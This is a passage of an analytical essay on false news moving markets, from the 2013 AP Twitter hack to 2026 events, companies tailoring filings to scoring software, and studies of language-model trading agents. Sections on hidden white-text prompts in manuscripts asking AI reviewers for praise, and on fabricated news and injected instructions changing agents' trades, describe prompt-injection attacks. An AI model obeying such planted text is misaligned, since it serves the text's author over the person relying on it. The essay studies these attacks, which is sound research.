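The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 0.93% in three minutes, a paper loss of $136.5 billion, according to Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013). WatersTechnology's *Post ‘Hash Crash,’ Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues* puts the loss at $121 billion and reports that oil prices and bond yields also fell. The Dow Jones index dropped from 14,697 to 14,554 and quickly recovered, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013).

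Within minutes, AP used another account to announce that it had been hacked. Its White House reporter, Julie Pace, told the journalists waiting for the daily briefing that the message was false, as The Washington Times (2013) reported, and the president's spokesman told them he had just been with Obama. By 1:45 the Dow was firmly up on the day, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *AP Twitter Account Hacked, Tweet About Obama Shakes Market* (2013).

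Nobody misread the message. It was plainly about the White House, and the hackers wanted people to believe exactly what it said. People went wrong on the fourth question, whether to believe it. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* attributes this failure to AP's reputation and to the check mark that Twitter gave to verified accounts. The mark was a surface feature that usually went with a trustworthy source. It showed that the account belonged to AP, but not that AP controlled it that afternoon.

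A better check was to compare the tweet with AP's news wire, the service that other news organisations rely on. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* pointed out that the message never appeared on the wire. Anyone with access to both could have noticed that AP had apparently told Twitter users, but not its paying customers, about an attack on the president. The US Justice Department later charged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that supported Syria's president, over this and other intrusions.

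### The tariff-pause headline, April 7, 2025

In the first days of April 2025, share prices had fallen after President Trump announced tariffs on imports from most of the world. At about 8:30 on Monday morning, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, whether the administration would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett began with "Yeah, you know" and went on that "the president is going to decide what the president's going to decide". Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*, traced how this turned into a headline that Trump was considering a 90-day pause for all countries except China:

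| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:09 | Share prices start climbing; the owners of two X accounts later say the headline was already circulating |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, a small account on X (formerly Twitter), posts the headline |
| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an account with 850,000 followers and no tie to Bloomberg News, posts it |
| 10:14 | The website ForexLive warns that the source is unclear; around this time CNBC's anchors repeat the claim on air |
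| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House press secretary calls it "fake news" |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X denies it too |

Reuters published a story based on CNBC's report before CNBC corrected it, and later withdrew the story and apologised. Share values swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to Dow Jones Market Data, as reported by NPR.

The swing therefore starts before the earliest post that anyone found on X. The minute between 10:08 and 10:09 may mean little, since someone measuring a rally would start from the last price before it. The two minutes between 10:09 and 10:11 are harder to dismiss. Hammer Capital's owner wrote that "trading desks" had begun sending the headline round at 10:09, and the owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told *The Wall Street Journal* that they first saw it at the same time. Both had a reason to deny starting it, but the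 price movement fits what they said. The headline most likely started somewhere off X, perhaps in a private feed or chat, though Czopek could not find its source.

If the headline came from the interview, whoever wrote it got the content wrong. A sympathetic listener could infer from Hassett's answer that he wasn't ruling out a pause, but he didn't mention an exception for China, so the writer must have invented that part or got it elsewhere. Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day delay of some tariffs for all countries except China. Possibly someone had heard about a real plan and attached Hassett's name to it, but that is only a guess, and on April 7 the White House denied that there was such a plan.

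People further down the chain understood the headline correctly but had to judge whether it was true, and several did so by looking at share prices. The Walter Bloomberg account's operators decided that the headline must be credible "given the market movement". CNBC's anchors brought it up to explain a sudden rally. But the headline had probably caused the rally, so the rally was not independent evidence for it. Reuters then relied on CNBC. By 10:20, someone counting sources might have found four or five, all of which may have gone back to one anonymous message.

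The meaning of the check mark had also changed since 2013. Hammer Capital had one because its owner paid for a subscription, and dozens of other accounts with paid marks repeated the headline. Kate Starbird, who studies disinformation at the University of Washington, told NPR that the new system made it harder to tell which accounts to trust. A trader or program that still treated the mark as proof of identity was relying on a connection that no longer held after X changed its rules.

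### The tanker post, March 10, 2026

In March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and very little oil was getting through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about 20 million barrels a day. On the afternoon of March 10, a post on US energy secretary Chris Wright's X account announced that the Navy had escorted an oil tanker through the strait "to ensure oil remains flowing to global markets", as quoted in Reuters' *US energy secretary deletes post about Navy escorting vessel* (2026). Oil prices dropped, since successful escorts might soon bring back much of the missing oil.

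The account deleted the false post, and the White House press secretary told reporters that the Navy had not escorted any vessel (Bloomberg, *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post*, 2026). The Energy Department blamed an "incorrectly captioned" video clip. Two days later, Wright took responsibility in an interview for what he called a miscommunication in his department (Bloomberg, *Wright Says He Takes ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous Tanker Post*, 2026).

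Accounts differ on how long the post was up. Bloomberg reported that it vanished "minutes later", and the press secretary said "pretty quickly", while the market news site investingLive put it at about 25 minutes. These accounts don't strictly contradict each other, but investingLive's figure is probably the best estimate because it is the only specific one and the site covers prices minute by minute.

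The size of the fall is harder to establish. Roytburg's *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* (2026) reported that West Texas Intermediate, the main US crude price, plunged as much as 19%, without giving the starting point. Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026) put the price at about $81 a barrel at 1:40 pm, 14% below Monday's settlement price, which implies a settlement of about $94. Bloomberg reported that prices "extended declines" after the post, and investingLive that the post had "further weighed" on oil, so the price was already falling. Roytburg described oil climbing back toward $90 earlier that Tuesday, but both accounts can be right, because $90 is still below Monday's settlement. If the 19% is measured from that settlement, some of the drop came before the post, but the amount can't be calculated without the price in the minute before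 Wright's account posted.

Other news was also moving oil prices. On Monday crude had reached $119, then lost nearly $34 within hours after Trump told CBS that the war was "very complete, pretty much". Much of Tuesday's fall reversed after the deletion. investingLive said the price had "mostly retraced" the move, while L'Orient Today's *US energy secretary's post saying US Navy escorted tanker* (2026) said only that oil had pared some of its losses.

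As in 2013, readers understood the message, but it was false. Checking the account would not have helped this time, because it was genuine, its owner still controlled it, and an energy secretary is well placed to know about tankers. Independent evidence might have helped. Argus Media noted that General Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said earlier that day that the military was still only assessing escorts. Ship-tracking data would have been less useful than usual, because most of the oil then getting through was on ships that had switched off their transponders.

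### Whether algorithms were to blame

According to Miedema's *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack*, "people in the market blamed automated trading" after the AP hack. Automated trading includes very different programs. News-reading programs, like those of RavenPack's customers, trade on what a text contains. Many others never look at text and trade on prices, so they may sell into a sharp fall whatever caused it. Google's crawler, which found an old article and helped to present it as new, didn't trade.

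The best evidence on who traded comes from 2013, and it is weak. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market data firm Nanex, told Stephen Gandel of Fortune that the first high-frequency trading firms reacted about 15 seconds after the tweet. Most trading programs respond within milliseconds, so he concluded that people made the first trades and that programs following the market joined in afterwards. He also estimated that 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared within 20 seconds. On his account, the programs made the fall worse without misreading anything.

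The fifteen-second delay rules out a program that sells as soon as it detects "explosion" and "White House" in a tweet from AP, but not one that waits for a burst of retweets, which could easily take that long to build up. Richard Brown, who ran the automated news business at Thomson Reuters, also thought the human response was the likelier cause and that electronic trading had sped up both the fall and the recovery. His job, as described in The Trade's *Don't make a hash of it!*, was selling news to trading programs, so he had a reason to prefer this explanation.

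Others took the opposite view with no better evidence. The Daily Dot described an industry consensus that the tweet had triggered selling by algorithms. Bart Chilton (2013), then a commissioner at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), used the episode in *Meltdown Moments* to argue for tighter regulation of fast traders. He thought it "likely" that they had made money on the way down and again on the way up, but he offered no data, and such profits would not show that they had started the fall. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* takes the more cautious position that causal claims are difficult because events moved so fast and the programs are secret.

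For 2008, Lei and Li (2012), in *Short‐lived information and order strategies*, examined the orders themselves. During the United episode traders made heavy use of intermarket sweep orders, which an exchange fills immediately without first checking for a better price elsewhere. Someone using them cares more about speed than about getting the best price. That shows that the traders were in a hurry, but a person and a program can both be in a hurry. (The published paper reports that these traders were aggressive in the size of their trades as well as the speed. Carvalho and colleagues describe an earlier draft as finding no increase in size.)

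In 2025, television anchors, a wire service and the owners of X accounts demonstrably acted on the headline, as did traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, who cheered. There is no comparable evidence about trading programs in 2025, or about who sold oil in 2026. Programs must have done a lot of the trading in both cases because they do a lot of all trading, so their presence in a crash is no sign that they caused it. By early 2010 they already accounted for about 51% of the volume in the main S&P 500 futures contract, according to the CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013).

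Trading firms' records could settle the matter because they would show which input triggered each order, but they are not public. After the AP hack, the CFTC examined trading in 28 futures contracts over the five minutes concerned. In a 2013 document, it asked whether orders should carry a label identifying the program that sent them, partly to make such investigations easier. Von Beschwitz and colleagues avoided this problem for ordinary newswire stories by comparing thousands of them, which is not possible with a single crash. Researchers who feed fabricated news to simulated traders can at least log every decision.

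Automated trading probably sped up some of these price moves, and a crawler's mistake about a date helped start the one in 2008. I know of no public evidence that a trading program started any of them by misreading a text.

### Halts, retractions and waiting for confirmation

An exchange can stop trading when a price moves too fast. US stock markets began phasing in a rule called "limit up-limit down" in April 2013. It sets a band above and below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole market when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. Some futures exchanges use much shorter pauses. The CFTC described one that stops trading for 5 to 20 seconds when a cascade of automatic sell orders threatens to push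 the price out of range.

These rules respond to price changes regardless of whether the news is true. The AP tweet lowered the S&P 500 by less than a seventh of the fall needed to trigger the market-wide halt. Only falls trigger that halt, so it cannot stop trading when a false report of good news, like the one in 2025, pushes prices up.

A pause helps most if the correction arrives before it ends. In 2008 Nasdaq halted trading in United's shares for 83 minutes, long enough for the denial and the explanation to reach everyone, and they reopened close to where they had started. A five-minute pause might have done less. One that began at 10:58 would have ended at 11:03, just as Bloomberg News put out the false headline. United's denial came 19 minutes after the fall began. In 2025 the White House's denial came 24 minutes after the rally began, and in 2026 the post may have been up for 25 minutes.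 A correction arrived within a few minutes only in 2013. Longer halts would cover these delays, but they would also lock in investors when the news was true. A halt by itself also doesn't help someone who has already sold at $3. Such trades are sometimes cancelled afterwards, and McIntyre (2008), in *UAL Confusion Clarification (UAUA)*, thought United's might be, based on past halts over false news.

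Retractions have the advantage of not delaying true news, but anyone who traded before the retraction bears the loss. Retractions can also be hard to interpret. When Wright's post disappeared, Reuters reported that the reason was unclear. An official might delete a post because it was false, or equally because it was true and revealed a naval operation. Traders who saw only the deletion could not be sure which until the White House spoke. The United case suggests that prices may take days to recover even after everyone has seen a clear retraction.

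The remaining option is to check before trading, and how long that takes depends on what might be wrong. Reading the United article as far as the share price would have taken a minute or so, and a program could have searched an archive for an earlier copy. Comparing AP's tweet with AP's wire might have taken seconds. Confirming the tariff headline required an answer from the White House, which CNBC took about 20 minutes to get.

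For a trader who makes money by being first, even seconds are expensive. Suppose a message is true with probability *p*. Let *d* be the profit that the trader gives up by waiting if it is true, and *l* the loss from acting at once if it is false. Trading at once pays better on average when:

*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *l*

If 999 out of 1,000 alerts from a news agency are genuine, a trader makes more money on average by acting without checking, unless the loss on a false alert is more than 999 times the profit lost by waiting to check a genuine one. These numbers are invented, but news agencies are right about explosions nearly all the time. A trader can therefore know that some alerts are false and still profit most by checking none. This calculation leaves out other people's losses, such as those of shareholders in the other four airlines.

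Competition makes this worse. The CFTC warned in 2013 that firms had an incentive to cut back their own safety checks, because every check adds delay, and that this could become a race to the bottom. The AP hack also prompted it to ask trading firms how far their programs used social media and whether they verified what they found there. But Hunsader expected that firms, having seen how far a tweet could move the market, would hurry to build programs that could read the next one faster.

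## Companies and authors who write for machine readers

The errors in RavenPack's records were mostly accidents, but a company that knows how programs score its reports can choose its words with the score in mind.

### How a known feature stops working

Suppose that 20% of companies have bad news to report, and that a certain word appears in 60% of their reports but only 20% of everyone else's. For a program that finds the word, the chance that the company has bad news is:

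P(bad news | word) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43%

The word more than doubles the chance of bad news. Suppose someone then publishes the scoring rule, and two-thirds of the bad-news companies that would have used the word replace it with a synonym. The word now appears in 20% of reports of both kinds, so finding it leaves the chance of bad news at 20%, the same as the program's estimate before reading the report. The word's absence used to lower the chance to 11%, but now it also leaves it at 20%. The numbers are invented, but the facts about the companies are the same before and after the rule is published.

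Whether a word loses information depends on which companies drop it. If all companies had halved their use of the word, the chance would still be 43%, so a falling word count does not prove that a word has become less informative. A word can also become less informative as it becomes more common. According to *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), passages about AI in US company filings grew about sixfold between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, while passages describing actual use of AI grew about threefold. The share describing actual use fell from roughly one in four to about one in seven. Companies may well have written the extra passages to impress people, so this is not evidence that they were writing for software.

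### Annual reports after the 2011 word list

*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence that companies write for software. US companies file annual and quarterly reports in a public database run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which logs the internet address behind each download. The researchers attributed a download to a machine if the address fetched filings from more than 50 companies in a day, or if it belonged to a known web crawler. Such downloads grew from about 361,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. A company writes a report before anyone downloads it, so the researchers used downloads of its earlier filings to estimate how many machine readers it could expect.

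This measure is indirect, because academics and data vendors also download filings in bulk and most companies have probably never looked at the logs. The published version of the paper adds a second measure, the share of a company owned by investors equipped with AI.

Companies that could expect more machine readers filed reports that were easier for programs to process. For example, a program could more easily separate the tables from the text and extract the numbers. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability.

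The researchers then looked at tone. A company might use fewer negative words because business is good or because it wants to sound cheerful to human readers. The publication of Loughran and McDonald's finance word list in 2011 made it possible to separate these motives from writing for software, because programs that scored financial text began to use the list and anyone could look up its words. Cao and colleagues compared a company's use of the listed words with its use of words that only the older Harvard dictionary counts as negative. A company trying to sound cheerful to people has no particular reason to avoid the listed words more than the Harvard ones, but a company writing for the new software does.

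Before 2011, use of the listed words relative to the Harvard ones followed similar trends at companies with many machine readers and companies with few. Afterwards, it fell at the companies with many. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads went with a modest fall of about 0.1 percentage points in the listed words' share of the text. Quartz's *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use* gives the average share as 1.63%, so a 40,000-word report would contain about 40 fewer listed words out of about 650.

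Companies with many machine readers may have recovered faster from the 2008 financial crisis, and this rival explanation is hard to rule out. Words on the finance list, such as "default" and "losses", track real trouble more closely than Harvard words such as "tax". A faster recovery would therefore have reduced these companies' use of "default" and "losses" but not of "tax". Adjusting for reported profits would remove only part of this difference.

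Two further results make an economic recovery a less likely explanation. The researchers treated the 2018 release of BERT, a language model that let software judge tone from context, as a second event, and again found evidence of a link between machine readership and less negative measured tone. The link was also stronger where a company had more to gain from a better score or less to fear from lawsuits over what it had written, a pattern that a recovery would not obviously produce.

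A 2020 version of the paper extended the idea to speech. Some investors use software to score the emotion in executives' voices in recordings of earnings calls, where executives discuss results with analysts. Cao and colleagues ran such software and found that executives at companies with many machine readers sounded more positive and excited. This is weaker evidence than the word counts, because there is nothing comparable to the 2011 word list to show whether the executives were speaking for the software. They might also sound excited because they expect a good year or because human listeners like enthusiasm.

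### Whether the listed words lost information

Cao and colleagues measured how often companies used the words, which leaves open whether the words became less informative. Zheng, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*, came closer to testing that. For each year from 1997 to 2018, they trained a simple model that represents each word as a list of numbers, a vector, based on the words that usually appear near it. They scored the strength of a negative word as:

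strength = cos(*v*, *n*) − cos(*v*, *p*)

Here *v* is the word's vector, *n* and *p* are the average vectors of the negative and positive words, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A negative word that keeps appearing in cheerful contexts becomes less strongly negative by this measure.

The listed negative words became weaker in annual reports, relative to the same words in news articles and in the question-and-answer part of earnings calls. The positive words showed no such change. This pattern fits deliberate rewording, because executives have months to edit an annual report but must answer analysts on the spot, and journalists have no reason to improve a company's score.

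The timing of the decline is weaker evidence of its cause. Zheng and colleagues found that the words were weaker after 2011 than before, but a steady decline would give that result whichever year they chose. The same test gave the same result for 2002, the year of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made companies disclose more about their weaknesses.

They also found that the share of negative words in annual reports was 85% higher in 2018 than in 1997. This and Cao and colleagues' finding can both be true, because Cao and colleagues compared companies with one another, and companies with many machine readers may have added fewer negative words than the rest. Zheng and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits explains the overall rise. A company worried about being sued lists everything that might go wrong, so its negative words reveal little about its actual problems, whether or not a program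 reads them.

Sentences that mixed negative and positive words also became about twice as common. That might be an attempt to soften bad news, for people or for programs.

Whatever the cause, the link between the listed negative words and returns weakened. In reports up to 2008, more of these words went with lower returns around the filing date, as Loughran and McDonald had found, but over the whole period to 2018 the relationship was no longer statistically significant. It still held for the one-third of the words that had kept the most strength. In the section where management discusses results, a one-standard-deviation increase in these words was associated with a 0.16% lower return over four days.

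Part of the weakness of Loughran and McDonald's list may have been there from the start. In *The colour of finance words*, García, Hu and Rohrer (2022) used an algorithm to build a word list from how share prices reacted to earnings calls. Without any text, their model explained 1.7% of the variation in those reactions. This rose to 2.1% with the words found only on Loughran and McDonald's list, 4.6% with those found only on the algorithm's list, and 5.4% with those found on both. Loughran and McDonald had evidently picked some very good words along with many that carried little information about prices, even in live speech.

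### Adapting to language models

Replacing "litigation" with an unlisted synonym should have little effect on a language model that knows both words. But language models have other weaknesses, such as sometimes neglecting the middle of a long document. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) describes a lab exercise based on this weakness, which Bradford Levy gives his students at the University of Chicago. One group tries to get a more favourable response from an AI model by reordering the sections of an annual report without changing their content, and another group tries to undo the bias. The article also reports that some companies draft their filings so that AI models will miss or play down unwelcome information, but it doesn't name any or give a number.

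In *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem describes asking ChatGPT and Gemini to score 80 management discussions from 20 large US companies for signs of writing aimed at machines. The scores rose steadily from 2021 to 2024. However, the signs included structured formatting and an impersonal, consistent tone, which a careful editor would also produce for human readers. The two chatbots largely agreed, but they applied the same rubric, so both could easily repeat its mistakes.

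Companies can also adapt by disclosing less. Bertomeu's *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* presents a model in which AI readers sometimes invent facts. Investors then trust what the AI reports a little less, which lowers the reward for voluntary disclosure, and the errors make a company's silence harder to detect. After the launch of ChatGPT, companies whose information AI processed more did reduce their voluntary disclosures.

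*More Than Human* found that AI-generated language became increasingly common in earnings calls from 2015 to 2024 and was more positive than other language. This language did not seem to help executives mislead investors, and those with the strongest motives to mislead used it less. A program could therefore record a rise in optimism that came partly from companies' writing tools, which would make tone less informative even if no one had tried to fool the program.

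### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

The clearest case of writing for a machine comes from academic publishing. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* recounts how, in July 2025, Nikkei Asia reporters found 17 research manuscripts on the public server arXiv containing hidden text addressed to AI systems. The text was white on a white background or too small to notice, but a program that extracts a file's words picks it up like any other text. Conferences and journals ask other researchers to review manuscripts, and some reviewers use a language model to do it.

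Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) sorted 18 such manuscripts by the content of their hidden text. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained a request for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two contained both. The other three contained a detailed outline of the review the authors wanted.

The Decoder reports that a professor at the South Korean university KAIST called the practice unacceptable and announced the withdrawal of a paper, while Waseda University in Japan defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI. Setting a trap for such reviewers is reasonable, but these authors used the hidden text to request praise. Requesting an odd, harmless phrase that an editor could look for would work just as well as a trap.

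*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of this research, cites controlled experiments in which hidden instructions led several AI review systems to give higher ratings and report fewer weaknesses. Some models were highly vulnerable and others much less so. The experiments do not show whether any of the manuscripts found in 2025 received a better review because of its hidden text.

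Unlike a keyword filter, a model that obeys such an instruction has worked out what the writer wanted. Its mistake is to treat a sentence written by the paper's author as though it came from the person who asked for the review. Better reading comprehension alone would not fix this, and might make the model better at following the instruction.

Authors can also raise their scores without hiding anything. In an experiment described in the same survey, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by 0.45 points on average. Editors can't detect this kind of rewriting by searching the file, as they can with white text.

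### Telling honest adaptation from manipulation

Much writing for machines is useful. US companies must attach standard tags to the figures in their filings so that programs can distinguish revenue from profit and thousands from millions. Thomson Reuters' *XBRL cuts AI errors in reading company filings, study finds* reports that when researchers tested AI on company filings, its main fault was garbling numbers the companies had disclosed, and that the tags seemed to reduce these mistakes. IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?* (2026) reports that AI answers were 71% accurate for companies with web-page annual reports and 54% accurate for companies with only PDFs, though the two groups may differ in other ways. Easier reading can also encourage openness. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which companies gave more detail after a new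 rule made their filings easier to process.

Hidden text is easy to classify, because an author who wanted to help readers would have no reason to make it invisible. Polished writing is harder to classify, because clearer papers do deserve somewhat higher scores. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) found that edits to presentation alone made AI reviews more favourable. The AI reviewers also credited the edited papers with stronger science, although the science had not changed, and repeated the papers' own descriptions of their importance. If a reviewer marks clarity and soundness separately, an edit to presentation alone should change only the clarity mark.

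A similar check would work for companies. Researchers could give one program the old version of a report and another the new one, and ask both the same factual questions. Clearer tables should produce more correct answers, including about the company's debts and lawsuits, while moving a lawsuit to the middle of the document should produce fewer. Comparing good years with bad ones would also help, because a company that formats its tables well only when profits are up is not doing it for the reader's sake.

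Avoiding a negative word isn't always manipulation. The Harvard dictionary counts "cancer" as negative, so a maker of cancer drugs that wrote "oncology" instead would get a better and more accurate score. A company that missed its loan payments and replaced "default" with a gentler word would also get a better score, even though it would be less accurate. The word counts look the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes information from outside the text, such as whether the company later paid its debts.

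## Trading agents built on language models

Unlike a word list, a language model can tell that "The court threw out the litigation" is good news for the defendant. Some investors now let such models place orders as well as read the news. In 2026, the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed (Wang and Saxena, *Fake News, Real Crashes*, 2026). Robinhood counted more than 150,000 accounts with connected agents by September, according to a companion paper, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026).

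### From a headline to an order

The agent that Wang and Saxena built for their tests is 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. On each trading day, the code sends the model a market snapshot *m* and a block of text *x*. The snapshot contains the stock's price and volume and some indicators calculated from past prices. The text contains news and social media posts. The model also receives the account's position and buying power, along with an instruction to follow trends, and it returns an order:

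π(*m*, *x*) = (*a*, *q*, *t*, *s*)

Here π is the agent, *a* is buy, sell or hold, and *q* is the number of shares. The prices for closing the position later are *t*, to take a profit, and *s*, to limit a loss. Nothing between the text and the order checks whether the text is true.

Other designs give the language model a smaller part. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a system in which one model forecasts the next day's price and a language model scores headlines from −1 to 1. The system combines the two:

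signal = *w*<sub>p</sub> × (forecast price change) + *w*<sub>n</sub> × (average headline score over seven days)

The two weights add up to 1. The system buys when the signal is above a threshold, sells short when it is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise holds cash.

More elaborate designs divide the decision among several model calls assigned the roles of analysts, a risk manager and a trader. One, TradingAgents, takes more than four minutes per decision. RavenPack's scores arrived in about 0.3 seconds, so an agent this slow must profit from news that faster programs have already traded on.

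### How well language models read headlines

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) collected headlines about 4,123 US companies and asked GPT-4 whether each was good, bad or uncertain news for the company's share price. The headlines date from October 2021 to May 2024. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have included the outcomes.

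A December 2023 headline reported that the health insurer Cigna had called off its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and planned a big stock buyback. A data vendor's software scored this as good news for Humana. GPT-4 classed it as bad news, because Humana's shareholders could lose the premium that a buyer would have paid. The headline doesn't mention a premium, so interpreting it correctly takes background knowledge, as interpreting Grice's reference letter does.

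Lopez-Lira and Tang tested the scores in bulk with a hypothetical portfolio that each day bought companies with good news and sold short those with bad news. For overnight news, the portfolio gained between the previous close and the next opening on 93.3% of days, but nobody could have earned that return without knowing the news in advance. From the opening onwards, when an investor could have traded, the portfolio gained on 58% of days and returned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs. The 93.3% is also not the model's accuracy on individual headlines, because a portfolio of many shares can gain almost every day even if the model misjudges a good number of them.

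An earlier version of the paper put ChatGPT's scores and a vendor's in the same regression, and only ChatGPT's still predicted the next day's returns. RavenPack had already matched the headlines to companies, so this is evidence that ChatGPT is better at assessing tone and consequences, not at identifying which company a story concerns.

Many other tests use older news, and a model may remember what happened next. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts to remove this advantage. In one, researchers trained a separate model for each year using only text published by then. A strategy based on these models had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. This implies at least 54% to 62% of the unrestricted models' apparent skill was genuine. In another study, the Sharpe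 ratios of trading agents fell by 51% to 62% once the test period moved past the end of their training data.

When a third study removed company names from old headlines, GPT-3.5's scores produced better returns. The model's general knowledge of a company had evidently interfered with its scoring of the news. A language model can therefore rely on a surface feature too, in this case a familiar name.

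Some skill remains after these corrections. According to *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, two of the main studies found a small but statistically significant profit after trading costs. That profit may be shrinking. The Sharpe ratio of Lopez-Lira and Tang's GPT-4 strategy fell from 6.54 in late 2021 to 1.22 in early 2024. They think this fits with more investors using language models. But the ratio had already dropped to 3.68 in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year, so much of the decline must have another cause.

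### What fabricated news does to an agent

All of this research used genuine headlines. To test the effect of a false one, Wang and Saxena recorded their agent's decision on each of 15 US stocks before and after adding one piece of fabricated text. They counted a success whenever the action or the number of shares changed. They collected about 10,000 decisions across all their experiments.

Fabricated news changed 62% of the trading agent's decisions. Text containing new instructions changed only 14%, or 16% excluding one kind that targeted tools the agent didn't have. In 150 runs with no added text, the decision never changed. The agent's task was to act on news, so a false report looked more like ordinary input than an order to abandon the task did.

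Reports of specific events worked 79% of the time, compared with 51% for vague claims about investors' mood. Two short reports of serious trouble among a company's executives changed the decision on all 15 stocks every time. In a separate test, Wang and Saxena surrounded false reports with up to 240 ordinary headlines, and the false reports still worked every time. However, none of the ordinary headlines contradicted the false reports, which makes the result less damning.

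A fake set of price indicators changed 91% of the agent's decisions when it would otherwise have done nothing, but only 12% when it was about to buy. In the second case, the real indicators already supported buying, and the fake ones gave it no reason to stop.

Larger and newer models did somewhat better, though not consistently. The table shows the share of decisions that changed in two smaller tests, both using items that had worked well on GPT-4o-mini. "Flagged" means that the false item was explicitly marked as adversarial, as in the main experiment.

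| Model | Five items, five stocks, flagged | Twelve items, three stocks, flagged | Twelve items, three stocks, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 45% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | not tested | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | not tested | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not tested | 0% | 46% |

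GPT-4o ignored the fake indicators completely, presumably because they conflicted with the real ones it was also shown. False reports of events changed 93% of its decisions, and nothing it could see contradicted them. False reports changed fewer of GPT-5's decisions (43%), but fake indicators changed more (60%).

### Misreading or misplaced trust

Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to surface markers of credibility rather than to verifiable evidence. In their most striking result, one report changed the agent's decision in every run. It no longer changed the decision in any run when they removed either the named source or the urgent wording, although the central claim stayed the same.

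This result comes from one claim about one stock, repeated five times. The agent gives nearly the same answer each time it is given the same text, so five repeats add little evidence beyond one. The deleted wording also included a phrase about a halt in trading, a further factual claim that would matter to any investor.

Even a cue that bears only on credibility can deserve this much weight. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of alarming reports with a named official source turn out to be true, but only 30% of those without one, and that a trader sells whenever a report is more likely true than false. The trader will sell on every report with a named source and no others. Editors insist on named sources for much the same reason. On this reading, the agent understood the report well enough, but nobody checked whether the source had really said it. The named source then worked like the check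 mark on AP's Twitter account, which made a false report look credible when the account was hacked in 2013.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by letting the agent look up the named source and find no such statement. The agent should then keep its position if it had trusted the report only because it couldn't check, but still sell if it was reacting to the wording.

The existing results give some support to both. When Wang and Saxena put a false report about one company into another company's feed, it changed only 7% of decisions, so the agent usually kept track of who the news was about. RavenPack's old software had failed at this with NetSuite. Describing a report as unconfirmed also cut its success by 60% to 80%, as it should. But a competent reader would surely distrust an item flagged as adversarial, and GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were about as likely to act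 on flagged items as on unflagged ones. Better reading would help there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disregarded every flagged item and still acted on 46% of the unflagged ones, where the text gave it much less to go on. (The flagged items came at the end of the feed and the others at the beginning, which may account for some of the difference.)

In a companion paper, Wang and Saxena tested three newer models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each managed 300 shares and saw an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company. Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold in every case. Nearly all of these sales were of the whole position. A missing source is evidently not enough to stop a sale, so the drop from 100% to 0% may be specific to that claim or to GPT-4o-mini.

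The researchers also tested the models on real hoaxes. All three models sold every time they were given a version of the fake Emulex press release of 2000. On the false AP tweet of 2013 and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023, DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, but Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions. In 307 of them, its reply included a note that the item needed confirmation. At least one model's replies therefore sometimes address, unprompted, the fourth question a reader can ask about a text, which is whether to believe it.

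Gemini's behaviour shows how easily such a test can mislead. It sold in 96% of decisions when the AP tweet referred to "the President", but in only 28% when the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did. In most of its other replies to the original, it identified the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. It had recognised an old hoax, and that ability would not help it with a new one. Neither paper tested the strongest models available in late 2026, so how often those would ask for confirmation is unknown.

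### Altered headlines

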